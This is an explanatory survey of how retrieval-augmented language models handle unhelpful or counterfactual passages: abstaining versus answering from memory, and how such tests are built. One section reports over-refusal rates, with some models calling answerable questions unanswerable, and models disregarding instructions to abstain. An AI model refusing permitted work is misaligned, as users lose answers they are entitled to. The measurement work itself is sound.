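# Implicit retrieval robustness in language models

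## Retrieved text and the two ways of handling its errors

Implicit retrieval robustness is a language model's ability to use retrieved text that helps it answer a question, and disregard retrieved text that doesn't, while answering directly, without a separate step to judge the text. Many systems run a search before the model answers and add the results to its input alongside the user's question. Some results are useless and can lead the model to a wrong answer. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Llama-2-13B was asked who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*. The model answered correctly without retrieval, but incorrectly when given a search result about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper.

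The label "implicit" comes from *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues, 2024), which tested seven models from 2023.

### What a model can answer unaided, and what retrieval adds

A model's parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers adjusted during training, and they hold a great deal of factual information. The model's own knowledge is what it can answer from these parameters, without any supplied text.

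That is less than the parameters hold. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. They tested storage by giving a model the source text up to the answer and having it supply the rest. They tested recall by asking four plain questions about each fact, in two phrasings and two directions (what a person did, and who did that thing). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. Wikipedia is also a favourable case, since model builders are likely to emphasise it in training. A company's internal manual or last week's news may not be in the parameters at all.

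Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses both gaps by searching a collection for text related to the question and giving that text to the model along with the question. Each piece of retrieved text is called a passage, and the passages given with one question are its context. In current systems, the passages often share the input with other material. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical input as a mixture of passages, tool results, bits of conversation and traces of the model's earlier steps.

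### How a retriever ranks passages, and why it gets them wrong

The retriever is the search component. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) describe the common "dense" kind in *The Power of Noise*. They split the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network turned each passage and the question into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers meant to capture the text's meaning. Each passage's score is the dot product of its embedding and the question's, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The model receives the passages with the highest scores. BM25, an older "sparse" method, scores passages by the words they share with the question.

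Both scores measure how closely a passage resembles the question, which is only a decent proxy for whether it contains the answer. In that experiment, the top passage contained the answer string for 25% of questions with a dense retriever called Contriever and for 30% with BM25. At least one of the top ten passages contained it for 61% and 67% of questions, respectively. Contriever is a weak retriever by later standards. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested several retrievers on the same family of questions with a smaller collection. The best found 75% of the relevant passages within its top ten, compared with 41% for Contriever.

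Fayyaz and colleagues also found that dense retrievers favoured short passages, passages with the matching sentence near the start, exact matches of a name over variant spellings, and passages that repeat the name. They then combined these biases in one test. For the question of who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one text repeated the title and added that the game had mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in a sentence surrounded by unrelated ones about a town in Nigeria. Over 250 such pairs, eight retrievers preferred the text with the answer between 0.4% and 8% of the time. The pairs were built to exploit these biases, and few real collections look like that. When the two texts differed only in whether the opening sentence held the answer, most of the retrievers scored the right one higher, though often by a smaller margin than brevity or position produced.

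Better training may not remove the problem altogether. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries*, as a 2025 paper of that title reports, because the embeddings blur particular entities and events, and training on keywords to sharpen them can cost the retriever its grasp of a passage's overall meaning. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a harder limit. Suppose a collection has $n$ documents, and for every possible set of $k$ of them some question should bring back exactly that set, with scores at least $2\gamma$ above all the rest. Then the embedding length $d$ must satisfy

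$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of such sets. For a million documents, sets of 100 and $\gamma = 0.1$, that is at least 425 numbers per embedding; for ten billion documents it is 809, while web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000. The true requirement is higher, because the bound ignores everything that makes real embeddings hard to learn. The limit bites hardest where a question needs many passages at once, and much less where a single passage would do.

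So retrieval errors will persist. A useless passage reaches the top of the list because it resembles an answer. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely a model was to answer from a useless passage when it had been told to decline. The higher the retriever had ranked the passage, the more likely the model was to answer. Adding a reranker, a second model that rescores the first results more carefully, made the useless passages near the top even more misleading on average. This result covers only useless passages, and a reranker also moves good passages up, so it is not a reason to use a worse retriever. But the errors that remain after a retriever improves are more likely to mislead the model.

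### One question with three passages

Cuconasu and colleagues illustrate the kinds of passage with a real search query: who owned the Millennium Falcon, the spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo?

| Kind of passage | What it contains | Answer present? |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian at a card game | Yes |
| Distracting | The ship appears many times in the films and has changed owners several times | No |
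| Unrelated | The novels of Richard Yates had good reviews and poor sales | No |

A gold passage provides the information needed to derive the correct answer. A distracting passage seems to answer the question, usually because it is on topic, but does not contain the answer. Some distracting passages contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, Amiraz and colleagues pair a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth with a sentence giving his son's birth date.

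Given only the gold passage, Llama-2-7B wrongly answered "Han Solo". It gave the same answer when distracting passages came before the gold one, but answered correctly when unrelated passages did. The first error shows that a model can fail to use an answer that is in its context. Over 10,000 questions, the model's accuracy fell from 56% with the gold passage alone to between 43% and 46% with one distracting passage added. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the apparent benefit of unrelated text under the original conditions, but found that it weakened or vanished with newer models, ordinary chat formatting and room for longer answers.

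Kukreja and colleagues use "counterfactual" for passages that state a false answer, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich." A distracting passage only lacks the answer, so a model that answers wrongly has to come up with the wrong answer itself.

### Judging the passages first, or answering directly

System builders can handle such passages in two broad ways. In the explicit approach, a separate step judges whether the passages are relevant before the system settles on an answer. In the implicit approach, the model is given the question and the passages and answers directly.

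| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| After the search | Judge the passages, then answer with them or without them | Answer |
| Training material | Questions, passages, answers and usually relevance labels | Questions, passages and answers |
| Record of how the system treated a passage | The judgement | Only the answer |

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the explicit approach gives finer-grained signals, but they attribute three drawbacks to it. It adds latency because the system does extra work on every question. It needs relevance labels, which are expensive to collect in large numbers, and automatic labelling avoids the human work but requires more computation or gives weaker results. It also passes on errors, since the model has to answer without any gold passage that the judge rejects, even if it would have read the passage well.

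Their experiments include no explicit system, so they did not test these arguments. The third has some support elsewhere. Yoran and colleagues built a relevance filter, which discards passages it judges irrelevant. It stopped retrieval from lowering accuracy but also threw out useful passages, which reduced the gains from retrieval. It also required the model to answer each question twice, with and without the passage. Whether these drawbacks outweigh the protection depends on how well the model handles irrelevant passages without a filter.

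### What a retrieval-robust model does

Later work mostly starts from Yoran and colleagues' definition of retrieval robustness, under which relevant retrieved context should improve a model's performance and irrelevant context should not hurt it. Both conditions are needed, because a model that ignored every passage would meet only the second, and one that trusted every passage would meet only the first.

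Shen and colleagues restate the two halves as two capabilities. Capability I is using helpful passages to answer accurately. Capability II is disregarding distracting passages and falling back on the model's own knowledge. The second is more specific than Yoran's wording because it includes what the model should do instead of using the passage. Some systems abstain from answering instead, but Shen and colleagues reject this approach because it makes the system depend on the retriever's accuracy.

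They write the ideal as a formula:

$$p_{\text{robust}}(a \mid q, c) = \begin{cases} \delta(a - a^*) & \text{if } a^* \in c \\ p(a \mid q) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ the retrieved context, $a$ any possible answer and $a^*$ the correct one. The letter $p$ is the probability that the model assigns, and the vertical bar means "given". Thus $p(a \mid q)$ is the probability of answer $a$ given the question alone, and $p_{\text{robust}}(a \mid q, c)$ is the probability an ideally robust model would assign to $a$ given the question and the context. The symbol $\in$ means "is contained in". The Dirac delta, $\delta$, puts all probability on a single point. For a list of possible answers, this means probability 1 for $a^*$ and 0 for every other answer.

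Suppose a model with no passages gives Calrissian a probability of 60%, Solo 25% and other names 15%. With the gold passage, the robust model would give Calrissian 100%. With the passage about the ship's many owners, its probabilities would stay at 60%, 25% and 15%.

The condition $a^* \in c$ is shorthand. Shen and colleagues count a context as helpful whenever the correct answer can be derived from it, which for some of their questions requires combining two passages. Because the condition depends on the correct answer, a tester with the answer key can apply it, but a system in use cannot. Under the second line of the formula, a model that answers incorrectly without the context may stay wrong with it and still count as robust.

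Shen and colleagues treat performance without context as the upper bound for performance with distracting context, which is probably a little too strict. In the storage test of Calderon and colleagues, models completed facts from surrounding text that lacked the answer, including many facts they could not recall from a bare question. An on-topic passage without the answer might occasionally prompt the same kind of recall, although a typical distracting passage is a much vaguer cue than the original article.

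### What "implicit" excludes

The implicit approach has no separate output for a relevance verdict, no component that filters passages before the model answers, and no branch that depends on either. Any training uses the correct final answer as its target, without relevance labels.

The implicit approach can still include a warning in the prompt. Shen and colleagues' prompt describes the context as information that "may or may not be helpful" and tells the model to use its own knowledge when it is unhelpful. They credit this instruction for distracting passages doing less damage in their tests than in earlier studies. Anyone comparing implicit results therefore first has to check whether the prompts include such an instruction.

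Implicit handling also allows a model to assess the passages without being told to. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning may assess the passages. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that Qwen and GPT models became markedly less robust when reasoning was switched off or cut to the minimum, even on questions that one passage could answer. It is plausible that the reasoning helped by judging the passages' relevance, but they did not examine whether it contained such judgements. A system that relies on this reasoning still counts as implicit because it has no designed judging step, but the reasoning takes up some of the time saved by omitting that step.

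Besides prompting, the main way to change how a model treats its context is further training. Fine-tuning trains an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually for one task, and adjusts its weights to make the desired answers more likely. Full fine-tuning lets all the weights change, which takes a lot of memory and computation for a large model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices that together have far fewer entries than $W_0$. After training, the two are added into a single matrix $W_0 + BA$, so the adapted model takes no more compute to run than the original (*BaLoRA*, 2026).

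## Deciding what a model should do when the passages do not help

Prompting and fine-tuning can both change how a model treats useless passages, but someone first has to decide what the model should do instead of using them. A tester has to make this decision before measuring robustness, because the same output can be robust under one target behaviour and a failure under another.

### One answer under three targets

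When the passages do not help, a model can answer from its own knowledge or abstain. A model that may state only what the passages support also refuses when they don't address the question. Unlike abstention, this rule limits what the model can say even when the passages do help, because it can't add to them or correct them from memory.

Suppose a model is asked who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo, and the only passage mentions that the ship has changed owners several times. The model correctly answers "Lando Calrissian" from memory. The first row of the table shows the score for that answer, and the other rows show the scores for other responses the model might have written.

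| Output | Fall back | Abstain | Passage-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lando Calrissian" | Success | Failure: it should have declined | Failure: no passage supports the name |
| "The passages do not say" | Failure, if the model can answer unaided | Success | Success |
| "Han Solo" | Failure, unless the model gives the same answer unaided | Failure | Failure |
| "The passages do not say, but from general knowledge it was Lando Calrissian" | Success | Depends on the tester's rules | Failure, if read strictly |

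The last row is probably what many users would like best, and a tester who has not planned for it will score it inconsistently.

A model's score can depend heavily on whether it is supposed to abstain or answer from memory. In *Toward Robust RALMs* (retrieval-augmented language models), Park and Lee (2024) gave models the top five Wikipedia passages for each question and told them to reply "unanswerable" if they could not find an answer there. One of their datasets was Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. When none of the five passages contained the answer string, GPT-4o-mini replied "unanswerable" to 44% of these questions, answered 2% correctly and gave some other answer to 54%. Its score is therefore 44% if the target is to abstain and 2% if the target is to answer from memory. The 2% is lower than what the model could have recalled, since the prompt asked it to decline.

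### Relevant passages and sufficient ones

All three targets depend on knowing whether the passages help. *SURE-RAG* (2026), a paper on checking evidence before a system answers, describes two common ways an on-topic passage can fall short. The passage may mention the right person or thing but not the relationship the question asks about, or the question may need two facts when the retriever has found only one.

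*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. A plausible answer is one that could answer the question, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. The reader may combine facts but may not assume missing ones. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient for the question of where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

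The definition of sufficient context does not mention the correct answer, so a system in use can apply it without an answer key. A context can therefore be sufficient and wrong. A passage stating that the capital of Germany is Munich is sufficient, but it isn't a gold passage. Under the formula for a retrieval-robust model, a model that would answer Berlin without the passage should still answer Berlin, whereas a passage-only model should answer Munich.

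Many testers, including Park and Lee, check whether the passages contain the answer string as a shortcut. Joren and colleagues compared this check with human labels on 115 deliberately difficult examples. It agreed with the labels on 81% of them and missed about a quarter of the sufficient contexts. A model that answers correctly from one of the missed contexts will look as if it failed to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time without seeing the correct answers.

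MuSiQue is a benchmark whose questions require combining two to four facts. The Gemini rater judged the supplied passages insufficient for 55% of a sample of questions that the benchmark's makers call answerable. Some of that 55% must be rater error, but a tester who assumes a benchmark's own passages are gold could easily blame a model for gaps in the data.

### The argument over abstaining

Shen and colleagues object that abstaining ties the system to the retriever's accuracy. For example, in Park and Lee's experiments, the top five passages contained the answer string for 68% of the Natural Questions. A model that abstained exactly when the passages lacked the answer could answer at most about 68% of the questions, however much it knew. If it knew the answers to half of the remaining 32% and fell back on that knowledge, it could answer up to 84%.

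Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Abstaining in every such case would lose those correct answers, so they advise against it. Not all of the answers came from memory alone. Some questions were yes-or-no, where a guess has an even chance of being right. For others, the passages supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. One question asked which role the star of *Claudine's Return* had played on the sitcom *Married... with Children*, and the context listed actresses but not their roles on the sitcom. A model that remembers the role can answer, but could not do so under a rule that limits it to the passages.

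But the correct answers arrive mixed with wrong ones, and the user can't tell which is which. A user can check an answer from a passage by reading the passage, but an uncited answer from memory comes with no source to check. Wrong answers can also far outnumber correct ones. In Park and Lee's experiment, the ratio was at least five to one for all eight models, on both of the question sets they analysed this way. Llama-2-7B gave a wrong answer to 96% of the unanswerable Natural Questions and the correct answer to 1.4%.

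This is much worse than 35–62%, and the set-ups explain at least part of the difference. Park and Lee used mostly small models and kept only questions whose passages lacked the answer string, while many of the contexts that Joren and colleagues call insufficient contain part of the answer. The larger models of 2024 had also stored more facts. Newer models store even more, but tests of storage and recall in GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro showed that they still fail to recall many facts when they answer without reasoning.

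Retrieval may also make a model less likely to decline questions it can't answer. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them. The rate fell from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is desirable, since some of the passages contained the answer. But when the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined. So a model that appears to fall back on its own knowledge may be answering questions it would have declined without the passages.

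Joren and colleagues describe a mixed ideal in which the model answers correctly when it can, whether from the passages or from memory, and otherwise abstains. This avoids capping accuracy at what the retriever finds and prevents the worst of the guessing, provided that the model can tell what it knows. Developers can train for it by rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones more heavily than refusals. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, argue that such training teaches a model the limits of its own knowledge but not how to judge evidence, because it rewards a correct remembered answer whatever the passages contain. That seems right, but it is a defect only if the developer wants answers to rest on the passages. For a general assistant, answering from memory when the passages do not help is close to the desired behaviour.

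### Models told to abstain often answer anyway

Even if a developer decides that a model should abstain, the model may not comply. Chen and colleagues gave 12 openly available models, from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones. They told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages.

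Models that refused more often when the passages were insufficient also tended to refuse questions they should have answered. Phi-4 answered the fewest questions with insufficient passages, 40.0%, but refused 18.3% of those with sufficient passages. Qwen3-14B answered 40.7% and wrongly refused 27.0%. The smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, answered nearly everything in both groups. Qwen3-32B perhaps had the best balance, answering 48.7% of the insufficient cases and refusing 11.7% of the sufficient ones. Park and Lee found the same trade-off in 2024, when the 7B version of Gemma recognised 52% of unanswerable Natural Questions but also called 29% of the answerable ones unanswerable. Testers therefore need to measure both rates, since a model can score perfectly on the insufficient cases by refusing everything.

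The 40.0–99.3% range counts every answer as a failure, including correct ones from memory, so it measures how often models disobeyed the instruction to abstain, not how often they answered wrongly. The models were also fairly small and wrote at most 24 tokens, roughly a sentence, which left no room for reasoning. Larger models that reason first might do considerably better.

### How paired tests keep the label hidden

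Testing whether a model abstains when it should requires contexts that lack the answer, but the easy ways of making them also reveal which questions are unanswerable. For example, if a tester pairs a passage with a question about something else, a model can pass just by noticing the change of subject. Chen and colleagues tested such pairs using SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They scored each question by the share of its words that appeared in the passage. This score ranked the answerable question above the unrelated one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 57.3% when the unanswerable questions were ones people had written about the same paragraph.

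To solve this, they build the sufficient and insufficient cases from the same material, changing either the question or the passages but not both. They illustrate the method with a question about the film *Parasite*.

| Version | Question | Passages | Missing fact | Possible giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | When was the director born? | Bong Joon-ho directed it; Bong was born in 1969 | None | |
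| Deletion | Same | Bong directed it | Birth year | Fewer passages |
| Substitution | Same | Bong directed it; the film won an award in 2019 | Birth year | Features of the new passage |
| Question swap | Where was the director born? | Same as the sufficient version | Birthplace | Wording of the question |

Deletion shortens the context, so a model could do well by treating short contexts as insufficient. Chen and colleagues therefore took their deletion pairs from NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events. Its contexts already range from 1 to 120 passages, and counting passages picks the sufficient context only 56% of the time. Substitution keeps the number of passages fixed, so counting them does not help. In a question swap, the new question must be one that someone could reasonably expect the passage to answer.

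No model can have memorised the invented news events, so a correct answer has to come from the passages or from luck. They are therefore well suited to testing abstention and passage-only answering, but they cannot test whether a model falls back on its own knowledge.

The precautions do not remove every giveaway. Chen and colleagues built substitution pairs from HotpotQA, another set of multi-fact questions. The replacement passage usually shared fewer of the question's important words, and a score based on that alone picked the sufficient context 94% of the time. Adding the same 20 passages to both contexts cut this to 51%, but a classifier that read only the passages, without the question, still picked correctly 74% of the time. Anyone who uses these pairs should run the same kind of check, and should credit a model with judging the evidence only if it beats the classifier's score.

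### Which target suits which use

For general questions, falling back on the model's own knowledge is usually sensible. The model knows a lot about widely discussed subjects, a wrong answer tends to do little harm, and the user can often look it up. Telling the user that the answer did not come from the passages removes much of the objection about checking, provided the model correctly reports where its answer came from.

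When a medical or legal record does not contain the answer, the model should abstain. If a patient's chart does not mention allergies, or a lease does not give an end date, the model has no knowledge of its own to use, and a guess could do harm. Joren and colleagues likewise say that a system should put accuracy ahead of answering often in medicine, and do the reverse in creative writing. A rule that the model use only the passages may be too strict for medical and legal records, though, because reading a chart takes outside knowledge, such as the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

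A model answering questions about company documents may give a plausible answer that doesn't come from them. If asked how much parental leave an employee gets, for example, it can easily give a figure typical of other employers. Requiring it to answer only from the passages prevents this and also stops it from "correcting" an unusual policy. However, it will then repeat outdated information if the handbook hasn't been updated.

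A refusal also need not be the last step. Park and Lee point out that when a model refuses because its passages lack the answer, the system can search again or ask the model the question without any passages. The second option recovers the accuracy that Shen and colleagues worry about losing, so their objection applies mainly to systems that show the user the refusal and stop. But it also makes the system an explicit one and requires a second call to the model.

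The prompt should state what the model should do when the passages do not help, as Shen and colleagues' prompt does when it wants the model to fall back on its own knowledge. Park and Lee asked for the word "unanswerable" because they found that models recognised such cases better with it than with a phrase like "I don't know". Without any instruction, a model follows the habits its developer trained into it, and developers publish only some of their guidance on this. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith say that Anthropic may issue more specific guidelines on subjects that include how to weigh search results of differing reliability. They also say that excessive caution has real downsides, which weighs against refusing by default. A test that leaves the instruction out will therefore measure the developer's preferences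 along with the model's ability to handle bad passages.

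## Building the test: passages and prompt

After choosing a target behaviour, a tester needs questions with known answers, passages that help, passages that do not, and a prompt that states the target. Changing the prompt alone can move the result by ten points or more.

### Three conditions for each question

Shen and colleagues ask a model each question with no context, with gold passages and with distracting passages. N, G and D are the model's average scores in these conditions. The rise from N to G shows how well the model uses helpful passages, and the fall from N to D shows how much distracting ones harm its performance.

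The tester needs both G and D to measure the two halves of retrieval robustness, and N to tell whether a low D means that the passages misled the model or that it never knew the answers.

Even with all three, D reveals little about falling back unless the model can answer the questions unaided. One of the five question sets that Shen and colleagues used, ePQA, asks about individual Amazon products. Llama-2-7B scored 45.2 on it with no context and 44.9 with distracting passages. This small drop is weak evidence of robustness, because the model knew almost nothing about the products and most of the questions were yes-or-no, so guessing already earned a decent score.

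In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) first ask each question without passages, then measure the harm from bad passages only on the questions the model got right. The drawback is that each model is tested on a different set of questions. Of 1,000 Chinese medical exam questions, GPT-5.6 answered 874 correctly without passages and Llama-3-8B only 412. A fair comparison between two models should use the questions that both answered correctly. Some of those answers will still be lucky guesses, since the exam is multiple choice.

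Real contexts often mix gold and distracting passages, so a tester can add a mixed context as a fourth condition. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) hide one gold passage among other text in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Because the answer is always present, this tests whether the model can find it, not whether it falls back on its own knowledge. Such a test should include small shares of distracting passages, since much of the performance loss came as their share rose from zero to 10%.

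The order of the passages also affects accuracy. When Cuconasu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a gold passage and 18 distracting ones, its accuracy was 38% with the gold passage next to the question, 23% with it farthest away and 18% with it in the middle. Gao and colleagues shuffle the passages. Amiraz and colleagues pair one gold passage with one distracting passage, run both orders and average the results.

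### Kinds of unhelpful passage

| Kind | Question | Unhelpful passage | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-topic | What colour was Napoleon's horse? | The colour of his first wife's horse | Cuconasu and colleagues |
| Unrelated | What is the capital of Germany? | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently | Kukreja and colleagues |
| Counterfactual | What was the founding city of the (invented) Aster Institute? | Southbridge, when the true answer is Northbridge | Zhou and colleagues |
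| Hypothetical | What is a traditional fifth-anniversary gift? | In ancient Rome, couples marked the day with a week-long hunting trip | Amiraz and colleagues |
| Hedged | How did the Egyptians build the pyramids? | They may have used a sloping embankment of brick, earth and sand | Amiraz and colleagues |
| Negated | Which film features the song "On the Road Again"? | Many people wrongly believe that it first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* | Amiraz and colleagues |

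With an on-topic or unrelated passage, the model has to notice that the answer is missing. Hedged and negated passages name a possible answer, so the model has to read how the passage qualifies it. A counterfactual passage states a false answer plainly, and the model can reject it only by trusting its own knowledge over the text, which a passage-only model should not do. Any report should therefore list results for counterfactual passages separately. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024), which compared many kinds of noise, found that counterfactual passages lowered accuracy the most.

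A passage without the answer can help. Kukreja and colleagues placed the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" before the question about Germany, and the model's score for "Berlin" went up, probably because the sentence served as a worked example. The unrelated sentence about computers lowered it. So D can occasionally exceed N even when the test is done correctly.

Counterfactual passages are the easiest kind to control. Zhou and colleagues start from a passage that supports the correct answer and change only the statement that contains it, for example by replacing one city with another. Any difference between the model's responses to the two versions comes from that edit. Six annotators checked whether 1,000 edited passages supported the false answer, kept the relationship that the question asks about, read fluently and no longer revealed the true answer. About 88% met all four criteria,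 and leaving out the rest barely changed the main result.

The false answer also has to stay in the same position within the passage. When told to trust the documents, the fifteen systems in that study adopted the false answer on 37.0% of trivia questions if it came at the end of the passage, 31.4% if at the beginning and 30.3% if in the middle. A smaller check on paired questions confirmed that the false answer had more influence at the end under that instruction, but did not confirm the difference between the beginning and the middle.

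A real search might never return an invented passage. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) checks for this by mixing the invented passages with real search results and having a reranker sort them all. On a version of Natural Questions with 10 to 33 passages per question, passages that contradicted the correct answer ranked between fourth and fifth on average, while passages labelled adversarial ranked between 19th and 20th. A system that keeps only its top few results would rarely pass the adversarial passages on to the model, so good performance on them matters little in practice.

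### Choosing distracting passages from a collection

Most tests use on-topic passages from the collection that the system searches. Shen and colleagues select theirs in three steps:

1. Retrieve the top ten passages for the question with a dense retriever trained on that collection.
2. For each passage, calculate the share of the correct answer's words that appear in it.
3. Keep the passage with the lowest share. If the question comes with several gold passages, keep the same number of distracting ones.

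Drawing the distracting passages from the top ten retrieved results keeps the test close to real use, where wrongly retrieved passages resemble ones that contain the answer. A passage on a plainly different subject would be too easy to dismiss. The number of distracting passages matches the number of gold passages because some questions combine facts, such as who was the father of the White Rabbit's creator. These questions need at least two gold passages, so using a single distracting passage would make the two contexts differ in length as well as content.

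Most of the selected passages shared no words with the answer, but about 2% contained more than half of its words. Some of those may have revealed the answer, which would raise D and make the model look slightly more robust than it is.

Word overlap misses more than that check can reveal. A passage containing "three" does not match the answer "3". The method hardly works for yes-or-no questions, because a product description can answer one without containing the word "yes". Joren and colleagues found that checking for the exact answer string also misses helpful passages.

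Later studies also check meaning. Gao and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to remove any candidate that contains the answer in any form. Amiraz and colleagues remove a passage if it contains the answer string, or if a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text implies another, labels the passage as implying the answer. Either check takes few resources and is worth adding to the three steps.

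The alternative is to give the model a retriever's results as they come, as Cuconasu and colleagues did in a second set of experiments. This measures the accuracy users would get. But the score combines how often the retriever finds the answer with how well the model performs when it doesn't. A better retriever would raise the score of an unchanged model, and the score is a poor guide to how the model would do with a different retriever.

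A tester can get some of both by running a real search and then separating the questions whose results contain the answer from the rest, as Park and Lee did. The two groups will probably differ in difficulty, because an obscure subject is hard for both the retriever and the model's memory. Each group therefore needs its own N. A tester who compared D from the failed searches with N over all questions would blame the passages for errors on questions that the model could never answer.

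### Measuring how distracting a passage is

On-topic passages vary widely in how much they mislead. Amiraz and colleagues put a number on this, the distracting effect. They give the model a question and one irrelevant passage, tell it to answer only from the passage, and tell it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is not there. The distracting effect of passage $p$ for question $q$ is

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - p^{\mathrm{LLM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

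where $p^{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is the probability that the model assigns to abstaining. If the model would abstain with probability 0.95, the distracting effect is 0.05. The method reads this probability from the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model doesn't have to write anything and the measurement is cheap.

One of their questions asks when the animated series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The answer is April 2005. A search returned a passage about a later English version that began on the same channel in September 2007. The passage's distracting effect was 1.0 for all seven models they tested, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

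They used the measure to compare ways of obtaining distracting passages, on 4,700 questions from four sets. Some methods retrieve existing text:

- **Standard retrieval** takes the highest-ranked passage that does not contain the answer.
- **Answer-skewed retrieval** subtracts the answer's embedding from the question's, so that the search favours text close to the question but far from the answer. The search vector is $E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a)$, where $E_Q$ and $E_D$ produce the embeddings of questions and documents and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the subtraction. They chose $\lambda = 1$. At 2 the results drifted off the subject, and at 0.5 they were almost the same as those of standard retrieval.

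They ran both with and without a reranker. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write on-topic, hypothetical, hedged and negated passages.

Standard retrieval produced some of the most distracting passages on every question set, especially with the reranker. Among the written passages, hedged ones were the most distracting. Written on-topic passages and those from answer-skewed retrieval without a reranker were among the least distracting. Standard retrieval with reranking most often produced the most distracting passage, but another method beat it on about 48% of questions. A worst-case test should therefore pool several methods and keep the most distracting passage for each question. Retrieved passages are better for estimating ordinary performance.

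Irrelevant passages distract more when they rank higher or come through a reranker, so the distracting passages in a test should come from the retriever and reranker that the system will use. A weaker search makes the test too easy. Shen and colleagues choose among the top ten by word overlap, not by rank, so their passages are probably less distracting on average than the highest-ranked irrelevant ones.

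Amiraz and colleagues ranked the passages by distracting effect for each model. The rankings agreed closely, and they conclude that the effect depends mostly on the passage, so a tester can reuse one set of distracting passages across models. The size of the effect still varied a great deal between models. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* scored 0.97 or more for all three 3-billion-parameter models, between 0.31 and 0.44 for the three models with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. If a tester selects the hardest passages using one of the models under comparison, that model will look worse than it should, so it is safer to use a model outside the comparison.

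The measure is an imperfect stand-in for robustness because it counts every answer as distraction, even a correct one from memory. Most passages scored near the maximum with Falcon-3-3B, partly because the model often ignored the instruction to abstain. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank passages for the same question. Passages scoring above 0.8 did reduce accuracy more when placed beside a gold passage than those scoring below 0.2. But a high score does not show that a passage would displace a correct answer the model already knows. Testing that requires comparing N and D under a prompt that lets the model fall back on its own knowledge.

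Written passages also need to be read before use, because they do not always match their labels. When asked for a hedged passage about "On the Road Again", Claude wrote one that mostly negates the wrong answer. For the question of who started "roses are red, violets are blue", a passage meant to negate wrong answers also traced early verses of this kind to the French poet Pierre de Ronsard, without negation. Llama-3.1-8B answered Ronsard instead of the correct answer, Edmund Spenser. The model had followed a false suggestion, but a tester who trusted the label would have recorded a failure to understand negation.

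### What the prompt tells the model to do

In the no-context condition, Shen and colleagues ask only for an answer of less than ten words. When they include passages, they add an instruction: "When the context is unhelpful, answer it with your own knowledge." They credit this instruction for smaller losses than those reported in earlier studies, such as that of Yoran and colleagues.

The explanation is plausible, but their experiments do not test it because every result they report uses the instruction. The earlier prompts also differed in other ways. Yoran and colleagues included worked examples in theirs. When the search results were poor, examples that contained the top search result led to worse answers than examples that contained no search results. They concluded that examples with the top result encourage a model to rely too much on irrelevant passages.

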